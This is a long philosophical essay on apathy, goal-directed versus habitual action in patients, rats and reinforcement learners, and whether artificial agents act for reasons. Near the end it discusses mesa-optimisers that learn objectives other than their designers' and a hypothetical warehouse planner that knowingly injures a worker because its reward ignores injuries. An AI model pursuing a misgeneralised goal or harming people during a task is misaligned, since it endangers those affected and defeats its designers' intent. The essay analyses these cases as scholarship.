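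Choices alone can't fully establish that apathetic patients give reward less weight, rather than giving effort more. If someone accepts an offer whenever she gives its reward more weight than its effort, halving the weight of every reward makes her refuse the same offers as doubling the weight of every effort. Pupil measurements provide separate evidence. People's pupils normally widen at the prospect of a reward, and in both diseases the pupils of apathetic patients widened less. Kalis and Kaiser, drawing partly on studies of schizophrenia and depression, think that some apathetic people also give too much weight to effort.

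Starting an action seems to be a separate problem. *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* reports that carers of apathetic people with Parkinson's disease often say the patients will do things only if someone prompts them. In the laboratory, it found that these patients still moved their eyes faster for larger rewards once a target had appeared, although their pupils reacted less. However, reward changed the speed of eye movements by only about 4 per cent, compared with up to 59 per cent for pupil size, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of speed.

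Researchers know less about persistence. *The anatomy of apathy* (Le Heron, Apps and Husain, 2018) lists it as one of three things that motivated behaviour depends on, along with readiness to start making an effort and learning which efforts are rewarded. If a person learns too little from good outcomes, going out will seem less worthwhile next time, however much she enjoyed it. And if she undervalues everything else she could be doing, getting up from the sofa may never seem worthwhile.

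### Force for instructions and force for money

In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) compared responses to instructions with responses to reward. They tested 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, all with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, and 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication for it. In one task, participants squeezed a hand grip with different levels of force, as instructed. In the other, the amount of money they could win depended on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal.

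The patients with auto-activation deficit adjusted their force to the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, and their skin responded to the money just as much. But only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards. Apathy probably has more than one cause, because apathetic Parkinson's patients showed roughly the reverse pattern. Their pupils reacted less to reward, but their eye movements still sped up.

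The failure to distinguish between sums of money is the study's most secure result. The lack of a difference between the groups in skin conductance or in following instructions is weaker evidence, because each group had only 13 people and a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The comparison group also had a disease that often causes apathy. Skin conductance measures arousal, not whether a person judges a larger sum to be worth more effort.

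The two tasks also differ in that an instruction tells the patient how hard to squeeze, whereas when money is offered the patient decides for himself. An experimenter could separate the effect of the money from the effect of having to choose by marking a level of force on a screen and offering various sums for reaching it. If patients reached the mark for a large sum but not for a small one, their problem would be with choosing a level of force. If the sum still made no difference, their problem would be with responding to money.

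People with severe depression also fail to work harder for more money. Cléry-Melin, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, tested 22 hospital patients with major depression and 26 healthy people. On each trial, participants saw a picture and then a coin worth one cent, ten cents or one euro, and the harder they squeezed, the more of the coin's value they won. Healthy people squeezed harder for the euro than for the cent, by 17.1 per cent of their highest recorded effort. The patients' difference was 0.4 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. Yet the patients squeezed 3.5 per cent harder after pleasant or unpleasant pictures than after neutral ones, so they were able to squeeze harder.

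Participants also rated how hard they had tried. For the same force, healthy people felt they were trying less hard when the euro was at stake, while patients felt they were trying harder. This suggests that the euro made some difference to the patients even though they did not squeeze harder for it. But the money was imaginary, because the hospital's ethics committee thought it unfair to penalise patients for their illness. Someone who sees no point in squeezing for an imaginary euro is not overlooking a reason. The ratings count somewhat against the view that the patients were simply indifferent, but the same experiment with real money would be better evidence.

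People can work harder for money without thinking about it. In *How the brain translates money into force* (2007), Pessiglione and colleagues found that healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums even when they cannot report how much is at stake. Patients who squeeze equally hard for every sum may therefore have lost an automatic increase in effort, and might still be able to act on reasons they have considered.

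### A patient whose response to reward returned

KD, a 41-year-old man, had strokes that damaged the globus pallidus, an output region of the basal ganglia, on both sides. In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) report that he recovered physically within days but changed from outgoing to withdrawn. He lost his job and then lacked the drive to claim unemployment benefit. He had been a music enthusiast, but after moving flat he didn't set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". His intelligence was normal, and he was not depressed. He knew he had changed but seemed to care very little.

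Adam and colleagues gave him two tasks that required him only to move his eyes. In the first, a light turned from red to amber to green, and he had to look at a target as soon as possible after it turned green. The reward in pence was

R = 150e^(−t/100)

where t is the number of milliseconds between the green light and the eye movement. A movement at 63 milliseconds earned about 80p, and one at 280 milliseconds about 9p. Moving before the light turned green cost 10p. People need about 200 milliseconds to plan and begin an eye movement, so winning a large reward meant preparing to move during amber, whose length varied, and risking the fine.

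Healthy men of about KD's age took this risk on 42 per cent of trials, moving before green or within 200 milliseconds of it. About half of these early movements incurred the fine. KD moved early on 8 per cent of trials and, unlike the others, did not do so more often as the session went on.

In the second task, a target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid. The paid side changed without warning every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy people looked at targets on the paid side slightly sooner than at targets on the other side, but KD did not. Adam and colleagues then gave him levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. An hour after the first dose he was moving early more and more often, and he did so in 43 per cent of the last 100 trials. They later took him off levodopa for four weeks, then gave him ropinirole, which stimulates dopamine receptors directly.

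| | Early movements | Winnings per trial | Time gained on the paid side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | 1 ms |
| KD after 12 to 24 weeks on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
| KD after four weeks without medication | About the same as before treatment | 14p | No significant gain |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

KD's life improved as well, most clearly on ropinirole. He talked more spontaneously, took more interest in what went on around him and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is in the normal range.

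Practice cannot easily explain these results. Healthy men who repeated the tasks an hour later did not improve in the same way, and KD's gains largely disappeared when he stopped taking levodopa. Levodopa also had no significant effect on healthy volunteers compared with a placebo. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that KD might have been reluctant to move early because he was wary of the fine, but the second task had no fine. Still, KD is one patient, and the researchers report no placebo test on him. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, describe a man of 26 who developed auto-activation deficit after a heroin overdose. Levodopa did not help him, though he recovered much of his drive over three years.

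It is also unclear what the drugs restored in KD. On medication, the time he gained on the paid side was at least about twice what healthy people gained. Ropinirole works much like the drugs that give some Parkinson's patients strong urges to gamble. His faster eye movements could therefore reflect stronger "wanting", without any improvement in how he responded to reasons. His new job is better evidence of such an improvement, because finding work usually takes a series of planned steps, most of which bring no immediate reward.

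### Accidie and the pull of reasons

Motivational internalism is the view that nobody can accept that she has a reason to do something without being at least slightly motivated to do it. Michael Stocker challenged this kind of view in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). One of his examples was accidie, a medieval word for the spiritual sorrow and lack of care that sometimes afflicted monks. Kalis and Kaiser explain that Stocker thought tiredness, illness, despair or apathy could reduce someone's desire to pursue what is good without changing her belief about how much good there is to pursue. She would still see the reasons but no longer feel drawn to act on them.

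An internalist can reply that apathy weakens motivation but does not eliminate it. This fits most of the evidence. Apathetic patients will work for a large enough reward, and when the doctor asked the woman who used to sew whether she would like to sew again, she said that part of her wanted to say yes. The grip-force study is more difficult for the internalist, because a larger sum did not make the patients squeeze harder. But they may have had a slight motivation that was too weak to affect their grip. Wanting a little more money is also different from seeing a reason that matters.

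Another reply is that recognising a reason motivates people only if their capacity for practical reasoning is working properly. This may be true, but it makes the principle much less useful for predicting what a patient will do. We would need to know whether the capacity was intact, and her failure to act might be our only evidence that it was not.

The professor said he taught because he ought to, and he took no pleasure in it. If he was right, his sense of duty still moved him after his enthusiasm had gone, which would count against the view that people act only on what they find attractive. But he also called his teaching a routine, so he may have taught mostly out of habit.

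### Failing to decide and failing to resist

Kalis and Kaiser think philosophers have treated accidie too much as a counterexample and too little as something to explain. Discussions of weakness of will usually concern someone who concludes she should do one thing and then does another. Kalis and Kaiser argue that a person can also be irrational by never reaching a conclusion about what to do. She may be unclear about her goals, like someone who hates her job and makes excuses to stay home but never quite thinks of looking for a new job. Or she may know what she wants but fail to think of a good way to get it.

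One objection is that she does nothing irrational at any particular moment, since she could always look for a job tomorrow. Kalis and Kaiser answer that irrationality belongs to the agent rather than to a single act. If she has a goal and enough ability and opportunity to achieve it, but still fails to, she is irrational even if we can't say when. They also argue that people can have goals without being clearly aware of them, and that careful questioning may reveal these goals.

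This describes some cases of apathy well, but not all. KD presumably knew how to set up a music system, so his problem was not a shortage of ideas. In the grip-force study, the experimenters supplied both the goal and the means, and the patients still did not respond to the size of the reward. The most severe cases are difficult for the opposite reason, which is that the patients may have no goals. Habib describes a retired police officer who made no plans and showed no sign of needs or desires. If he really had no goals, he was not failing to pursue them, and the charge of irrationality does not apply.

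*Temptation and Apathy*, by Bermúdez, Berthelette and colleagues, starts instead with people who have already made a commitment. Sanjay has promised himself that he will exercise today. He isn't tired and there is nothing good on television, but he can't get himself to start. Bermúdez and colleagues call this apathy because his motivation to exercise would be too weak even if nothing competed with it. They contrast him with Annemarie, who has committed herself to crossing a glass bridge but freezes out of fear. She has a strong motivation to stay where she is, which they count as a temptation in a broad sense.

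Bermúdez and colleagues deny that Sanjay is giving in to a temptation to skip his exercise. They argue that temptation typically makes people reopen a decision, whereas apathy keeps them from finishing one. Sanjay keeps wondering whether to run or go to the gym, and whether to leave now or in five minutes. But the professor sat for long periods without thinking about anything, so endless deliberation can't be essential to apathy. Their other criterion seems more reliable. If we take away whatever competes with the commitment, a tempted person will act and an apathetic one will not. An apathetic person who switches off an enjoyable programme may still be sitting on the sofa an hour later.

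This difference affects which strategies help. A person who craves cocaine can avoid the street where she used to buy it, but an apathetic person has nothing comparable to avoid. Bermúdez and colleagues therefore expect that overcoming apathy more often requires people to change how they think about a task than resisting temptation does, for example by making the task a game or promising themselves a treat. They asked 25 people what they would do in various situations, and the answers broadly matched this expectation. Removing something from the surroundings was the most common suggestion for temptation and the least common for apathy.

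The advice may work for Sanjay, but it seems unsuitable for patients with severe apathy. A promised treat is an incentive, and many of them respond weakly to incentives. They would also have to think of the strategy and begin it themselves, which is what they find hardest. The clinical reports suggest that a prompt from another person is more likely to help.

### Receptive but not reactive?

These patients seem at first to be receptive to reasons but not reactive to them, in that they recognise reasons but do not act on them. KD knew he had changed and understood his situation. The depressed patients felt they were trying harder for a euro, but they squeezed no harder.

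But we know what many of these patients recognise mainly from asking them. Fischer and Ravizza test receptivity by imagining an interviewer who questions the agent about her reasons, and the professor would probably have done well in such an interview. He reported having no thoughts at all when left alone, however, so it is doubtful that he was recognising any reasons then. The young woman on the bench was later badly sunburnt on a beach because she did not move when the shade did. It is unclear from the reports whether she noticed the sun and stayed where she was, or whether the need to move never occurred to her. An interview gives patients the stimulation they lack in everyday life, so judging their receptivity by interview will tend to overestimate it.

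Prompting raises a similar problem for reactivity. If the woman would have left the bench when her parents told her to come home, then she would have acted on a sufficient reason. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, one such reaction is enough, so she could count as responsible for sitting there all day. That is even harder to believe than their verdict on Fred, who would leave his house only for a fire. They could avoid it by saying that a prompt activates a different mechanism, and that the one operating when nobody speaks to her responds to almost nothing. Burdman's view that control depends partly on circumstances fits her better, because she has some control when other people prompt her and very little when they don't.

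All this assumes that a patient who obeys an instruction is responding to a reason. A doctor's request normally does count in favour of doing what the doctor asks. The patients in the grip-force study also matched their force to different instructions, and the professor's answers fitted the questions, so both were responding to what people said and not merely to the sound of a voice. But understanding an instruction is not the same as taking it as a reason. After a lifetime of doing what people ask, a request might set off the right action as a cue, much as the bell got Nora out of the bar. (The same question arises about language models, which developers train to follow instructions.)

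The neurologists who described the woman on the bench also observed that such patients tend to stop what they are doing unless someone keeps prompting them. We would expect this if the prompt is a cue, because the reason to finish a task usually remains after the prompting stops. However, a patient who acts for a reason but cannot persist would also stop.

A better test would keep the instruction the same and remove the reason to follow it. Before the grip task, the experimenter could explain that a loudspeaker will sometimes say "squeeze hard" only because a technician is checking the sound, and that a blue light will be on when this happens. A patient who squeezes when the light is off and rests when it is on is taking account of why the instruction was given. If he can explain what the light means but squeezes anyway, he is probably responding to the words as a cue.

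## Tests that change the outcome, in animals and learning machines

Rats can't be told that an instruction doesn't count while a blue light is on. So to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food, psychologists make the food worthless, or deliver it whether or not the rat presses, and see whether the pressing stops. This is like letting Nora discover that the £20 note is a forgery. Computer scientists can say which kinds of learning program would pass these tests, and at least one philosopher thinks programs of those kinds can act for reasons.

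### Spoiling the food

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend their 1990 rule that we should explain an animal's action by its mental states only if experiments show that the action comes from a belief about what it will cause and a desire for that result. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give the two criteria that psychologists now use. An action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what it brings about and the agent wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is a response that past rewards have attached to a situation, and it does not depend on what the outcome is worth now.

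Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on a desire for its outcome. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe Adams and Dickinson's classic experiment in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Back in their home cages, they either eat pellets until they are full or get a drug that makes them sick after eating pellets. They then return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. After moderate training, they press less than rats whose pellets were not devalued, but after very long training they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

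The experimenters withhold food during the test because a rat that received the spoiled pellets again could learn from them to stop pressing the lever. The overtrained rat would learn this too, so it is still incentive-sensitive in the long run. But it can't stop based only on what it already knows, which is that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a fuller version of the experiment, in which a rat can take two actions, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution. The experimenters then let it fill up on one of the foods. If a rat that has filled up on pellets neglects the lever but keeps pulling the chain, tiredness or fullness alone doesn't explain its behavior.

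Contingency degradation tests for the belief. The food stays as good as ever, but the experimenters start delivering it independently of the lever. Psychologists measure how much difference pressing makes by subtracting one probability from another:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If pressing brings food 60 per cent of the time and waiting never does, ΔP is 0.6. If waiting also brings food 60 per cent of the time, ΔP is zero, although pressing still brings food as often as before. Rats press less after this change, which suggests that they had learned how much pressing raised their chance of getting food, and not just that food tends to follow pressing.

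Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails these tests badly. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that food followed. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. The signal stopped predicting food, and the pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might still believe its approach brings food, since it gets some food anyway. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this belief should be weakest just after the bird has got food by not pecking, which is when it starts to peck again. The pecking looks more like the "wanting" that a cue triggers than like an attempt to get food.

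Failing a test is harder to interpret than passing one. Dickinson and Dawson found that when rats are thirsty instead of hungry, they adjust their behaviour to the new value of sugar solution only if they have already tried both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. The other rats have no way of knowing what the solution is worth to them when they are thirsty. An experimenter who saw no change in their behaviour might wrongly conclude that they were acting out of habit. In the terms that Fischer and Ravizza use for people, a rat that seems not to react to a reason may never have been in a position to recognise it.

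### Why habits are hard to produce in people

If long practice turns actions into habits, people who practise longer should also change their behaviour less when the outcome loses its value. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show this. Their participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day's practice stopped pressing for that snack, while those with three days' practice carried on.

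De Wit and colleagues failed five times to find such an effect. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, after two or 33 practice trials with each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Extra practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist. Two of the other attempts used Tricomi's own task.

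Two later teams also failed to replicate Tricomi's result, but most people in both groups kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack. The teams concluded that the task produces habits within a single day. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that the snack had not lost its value. Participants knew they would not have to eat their winnings during the test and could save them for later. So the researchers replaced snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes a loss. Of 107 students, 71 now clearly adjusted their behaviour, and a larger share did so after three days' practice than after one. Those who adjusted less also tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant, so they may have misunderstood the instructions. Many of the apparent habits were probably attempts to get something the person still wanted.

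Contingency degradation has not worked any better. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) gave people four times as much practice with one response as with another. During practice, responding brought coins 60 per cent of the time and waiting brought none. In the test, waiting brought coins 90 per cent of the time. In the first of three experiments, people went from responding in about nine seconds out of ten to responding in fewer than four, and the extra practice made no difference.

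People presumably do have habits, but laboratory practice may be too short to form them. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports inducing habits with a smartphone game that people played for up to ten days during their ordinary lives. People may also overrule their habits when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people reverted to practised responses when they had to respond very quickly, but responded correctly when they had longer. However, *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports different results from two tests that both used time pressure, so it is not yet clear what time pressure reveals. Even in animals, researchers do not always find that long training produces habits, as *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* points out.

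These failures affect what we can conclude about addiction. Some studies have found that people with addictions respond less to devaluation, which might mean that their drug use has become a habit. De Wit and colleagues think that such results in compulsive people more likely reflect weak goal-directed control than strong habits. If the devaluation did not work, the results might reflect neither.

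### Stored values and planned ones

Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward. At each step, the program observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns it as much reward as possible over time. Dolan and Dayan explain that researchers have linked habits with model-free reinforcement learning and goal-directed actions with model-based reinforcement learning.

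A model-free learner stores a value, Q(s, a), for taking action a in state s. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes how a common method corrects this value after each action. With a learning rate, α, to set the size of the correction, the rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward the learner has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next state, and γ is again the discount for delay. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which was 5 in the strawberry example. Because the rule includes the value of the next state, a reward can also raise the stored values of the earlier actions that led to it. A program learning an Atari game can therefore assign a high value to a move that scores no points but leads to a position from which it can score many.

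A model-based learner stores its knowledge in two parts, what each action leads to and how good each result is, and combines them when it has to choose. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the calculation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′)[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. The learner multiplies the value of each possible next state, including the best it could do from there, by the probability of reaching that state, and adds up the products.

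Suppose that pressing a lever always brings food worth 10 and nothing else. Both learners value the press at 10. Then the food becomes worthless, and both learners find this out away from the lever. The planner replaces 10 with 0 in its calculation, so the value of pressing drops to 0 before the planner presses again. The model-free learner has only the stored value of 10, which it can't change without pressing. If α is 0.5, its first press after the food loses its value produces an error of 0 − 10, and adding half of that lowers the stored value to 5. The next press lowers it to 2.5.

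| Value of pressing | Before | Food spoiled, no press yet | After one press | After two presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Model-based | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is also why experimenters need a comparison group. In the rat experiment, the lever delivers nothing during the test, so the stored value would fall from 10 to 5 to 2.5 even in a rat whose food was still good. The two groups would press equally often if rats relied only on stored values, but if rats plan, the group with spoiled food should press less from the start.

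Contingency degradation separates the two kinds of learner less clearly. A planner that finds out about the free food will stop pressing at once, but a rat usually has to find out by waiting and being fed. That experience also raises the value that a model-free learner stores for waiting, so it will eventually press less too. The test then depends on which learner changes faster.

People seem to use both methods. Dolan and Dayan describe a game in which a first choice usually leads to one of two second stages but occasionally leads to the other. For example, if the left button usually leads to a red room and the right button to a blue one, a player might press left, end up in the blue room by chance, and win money there. A model-free learner will then be more inclined to press left again, because pressing left was followed by a win, whereas a planner will be more inclined to press right,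 because the right button usually leads to the blue room. People's choices fit a mixture of the two, and players doing another demanding task at the same time relied mostly on the model-free method. Levodopa, the drug that first revived KD's response to reward, made healthy players plan more.

### Which machines act for reasons

Butlin begins by asking which programs are agents. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system acts when it has learned to produce some behaviour in response to an internal state, partly because that state indicates something about the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. Butlin points out that AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, meets it too. AlexNet has learned to answer "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

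Butlin argues that AlexNet differs from a reinforcement learner because its answers don't affect which picture it sees next, and its training only compares each answer with the correct one. A reinforcement learner's actions change what it will face next, and it learns to exploit this, coming to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. Butlin thinks this is enough for minimal agency, even without planning, so the model-free learner that keeps pressing for spoiled food is an agent in this sense.

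Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a stronger claim about systems that use a model of their environment to search through the possible consequences of their actions. He concludes that these systems can do something we may reasonably call action for reasons.

The lever example shows why this is plausible. The planner's calculation separately represents the fact that pressing brings food and what food is worth, and the planner presses because of the two together. These correspond closely to the belief and desire that Heyes and Dickinson look for in animals, and that Davidson thought must cause an action done for a reason. The model-free learner's value of 10 does not separate the two. It records that pressing has been rewarded, but does not represent food. If asked which consideration the model-free learner acted on, we would have no good answer.

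This is still a modest kind of acting for reasons. Schlosser requires a readiness to cite the consideration when explaining oneself, which a planner that only plays board games lacks, and Korsgaard would say that the planner never steps back from its calculation to endorse it. Dolan and Dayan also discuss the idea that a planning system may train a model-free one, for instance by replaying past experience while the animal rests. An action chosen from a value stored this way is harder to classify, because it would come from planning but fail the devaluation test. It resembles the action of the man who locks his front door without thinking, except that he could still say why people lock doors.

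### Intention without a plan

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even model-free learners can have intentions. Their interest is partly legal, because the rules on fraud and some competition offences depend on intent, and the law could not apply these rules to model-free programs if such programs can't intend anything. They also note that people often act intentionally without deliberating.

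Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone intends a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Planning is not part of the definition. They suggest that a program wants what its reward function rewards, and that it has something like the belief if it found in training that a certain action made the result more likely and its policy now favours that action for this reason. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since the program has no representation of what its action will lead to.

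So they turn to another of Duff's tests, on which an agent intends the effects without which she would consider her action a failure. Many reinforcement learners store an expected reward, and the actual reward can fall short of it. When the model-free learner presses the lever with an expected reward of 10 and gets 0, it computes an error of −10, which is at least a little like failure.

But the error measures only reward. If the lever delivered juice worth 10 instead of food worth 10, the error would be zero, and the learner would register complete success. At most, then, the test shows that the learner intends to get reward. A lawyer asking whether a trading program meant to drive a rival out of business needs to know whether it intended that particular result. Ashton and Franklin would look for such an intention by analysing causes from outside the system. They suggest that a recommender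 system might intend to change what its users like if that is the only way it can keep them engaged, because an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.

Once training is over, the policy is fixed and the program simply looks up what to do. Ashton and Franklin concede that we may then be able to call it intentional only if we consider it together with its training environment, which makes its intention partly a fact about its history. Heyes and Dickinson object to a similar move in the case of animals. They say that evolution can make a creature's behaviour fit its surroundings very well, but the rationality that matters belongs to the individual's own psychology. The comparison isn't quite fair to Ashton and Franklin, since the program itself did the learning. But that past learning only explains why the program has its policy, and doesn't enable it to take account of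 a change now.

Butlin may therefore be right, and so may Ashton and Franklin. Courts could have good grounds for a notion of intention that covers any system trained to bring about a result. But acting for a reason seems to require that the agent would respond if the reason disappeared, and the model-free learner responds only after it has acted a few times without getting the reward.

### Finding agents by changing their world

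Researchers in AI safety have turned the same tests into general definitions. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses the example of Mr Jones, who turns on a sprinkler to make his grass greener. He has options and his actions have consequences, but on this account the most important mark of a goal-directed agent is that it adapts, or does things for reasons. If the sprinkler had no effect on the grass, Mr Jones would presumably leave it off.

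In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. To find out whether one variable affects another, an experimenter changes the first while holding everything else fixed and checks whether the second changes. Kenton and colleagues look for agents by applying this test to the rules that connect variables as well as to the variables themselves. With the rat, the experimenter would change the rule by which pressing produces food (a form of contingency degradation) or how much the rat gains from food (a form of devaluation), and see whether the rat's policy changes.

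On this definition, the verdict on a model-free program depends on when the change happens. If the experimenter rewires the lever before training, the program will learn a different policy, so the program and its training together adapt. If she rewires it after training has fixed the policy, the policy stays the same. Ashton and Franklin concede much the same point.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) uses a similar method to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose a rat crosses a cold floor to press a lever, which clicks and delivers food. If the food were guaranteed, the rat would do just as well to stay where it was, so it presses the lever to get food. If only the click were guaranteed, the rat would still have to cross the floor to get food, so the click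 is a side effect. When the lever brings both food and water, guaranteeing only the food may not be enough to make staying just as good, so the definition considers sets of outcomes together. This helps with cases like Nora's, where she has both a promise and £20 to leave for. Guaranteeing either one would still leave her a reason to go, so both must be guaranteed to show what she was after.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some allowance for error, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes the correct way 80 per cent of the time. Assuming that the mouse is after the cheese then improves our predictions by about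 0.28 bits per choice, out of a possible 1. A mouse that goes the correct way half the time scores zero. Because the measure uses only behaviour, a planner and a well-trained model-free learner will get the same score as long as nothing changes. Telling them apart still requires changing the outcome, for example by spoiling the cheese.

Any such test also needs a situation in which the agent's choice changes the outcome. Liljeholm imagines someone who is equally hungry and thirsty and must choose between two rooms, each with two buttons. In one room, the first button usually gives food and the second usually gives water. In the other, both buttons give the same mixture. All the buttons have the same value for now, but only in the first room can she switch to the water button when she has eaten enough. If an experimenter devalued food in the second room, even a perfect planner would have no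 reason to prefer either button.

### A goal the agent cannot question

All these tests take the agent's goal as given. Devaluation changes what the food is worth to the rat and tests whether the rat adjusts its behavior accordingly, but not whether the rat could come to see that it should want something else.

Suppose a planner directs robots in a warehouse, and its reward is the number of parcels they deliver. It changes its routes as soon as a door closes, and if the company stops rewarding it for one kind of parcel, it stops delivering that kind at once. It passes both standard criteria, and on Butlin's view it may act for reasons. Its model also correctly predicts that the fastest route will injure a worker. The planner takes that route because its reward function gives injuries no weight, so the predicted injury doesn't count against it.

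By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, this is a failure of receptivity, because the planner recognises no moral reasons. If an engineer added a penalty for injuries, the planner would avoid them, but this would show only that it responds to penalties. On a desire-based theory of reasons, the planner may have no other reason to avoid the injury, since the injury frustrates none of its desires. On a value-based theory, the worker's safety was a reason even without the penalty, and the planner failed to recognise it.

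To test for this, an experimenter would have to leave the reward function alone and give the planner a good argument against maximising parcels. The argument might persuade a person in charge of the warehouse to change her aim, but the planner could at most use it to predict what other people will do. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, asks whether an agent built on reinforcement learning can be morally responsible for what it does. One obvious reason for doubt is that the agent cannot revise its reward function.

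## Whether an artificial agent can have reasons of its own

The warehouse planner uses its reward function every time it picks a route. A language model's developers use a reward to adjust it during training, but the finished model answers people without receiving one. So before asking whether such a system can have reasons of its own, we need to separate several things that people might call its incentives or reasons.

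### Four things a model might act on

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' emails. During training, people scored the model's answers and preferred the polite, careful ones. The company has instructed it to settle every complaint in one reply. Priya, a customer, writes that her new electric heater gives off sparks, and offers a $200 tip for a refund today. The model's reply tells her to unplug the heater.

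The scores were the training reward. The $200 is a reward promised in the prompt, the text the model is given to respond to. Settling the complaint in one reply is a goal set by the model's user, here the company. The sparks count in favour of telling Priya to unplug the heater, so they are a normative reason for that advice whatever happens inside the model. They are the model's motivating reason only if the model represents them as favouring the advice and gives the advice because of this. If training has merely made the word "sparks" a cue for a standard warning, the model might also advise unplugging a cigarette lighter, which has no plug.

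A trained system need not want its training reward, although Ashton and Franklin suggest that it does. The training algorithm uses the reward only to change the system's internal settings so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and the system need not represent the reward at all. For example, a program might be trained on 1,000 mazes, earning a point each time it reaches some cheese that is always in the top right corner. A program that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the top right corner would both earn 1,000 points, so the reward does not favour either. If the cheese then appears in a random corner of each new maze, the first program still earns every point, but the second earns only about a quarter of them, because it was pursuing the corner rather than the cheese or the points.

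Hubinger and colleagues call a system a mesa-optimiser if it emerges from training with an objective of its own, which may differ from the one its designers used. Sekatskaya (2026) draws on their work in *Against Coercion* and points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next word, but that this does not describe how the model does it. A system could also learn to pursue high scores for their own sake. Finding out which objective a system has learned requires experiments on that system.

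### Beliefs, desires and reflection

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency. The others are pursuing goals, acting and learning independently, affecting the world directly, and planning ahead. A system can score high on one and low on another. People with locked-in syndrome who can move only their eyes, for example, have as many reasons as anyone else but very little power to affect the world.

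Butlin thinks that a program acts for reasons if it searches through the consequences of its actions, but Dung counts this ability only as an advanced way of pursuing goals. The human brain also calculates the outcomes of movements in ways that a person cannot experience or reflect on, and those calculations do not seem to be her reasons. Dung therefore asks for beliefs that belong to the system as a whole. They must represent things and their properties, change with new evidence, and be separate enough from the system's goals to combine with different ones. The system must also be able to consider its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them. Dung proposes that these abilities are enough for acting for reasons, even without consciousness, but leaves open whether they are all necessary.

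The company's model would have something like the right belief if its information about the sparks affected its answers to other questions, such as whether Priya can leave the heater on overnight. It should also drop its warning if she explains that the sparks came from a firework outside. To meet Dung's condition about reflection, it would have to be able to evaluate whether settling the complaint in one reply is a good enough reason to leave out a safety question.

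There is good evidence that language models have internal states that represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or describing the board. The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Other studies have found that a model's outputs depend on such internal states.

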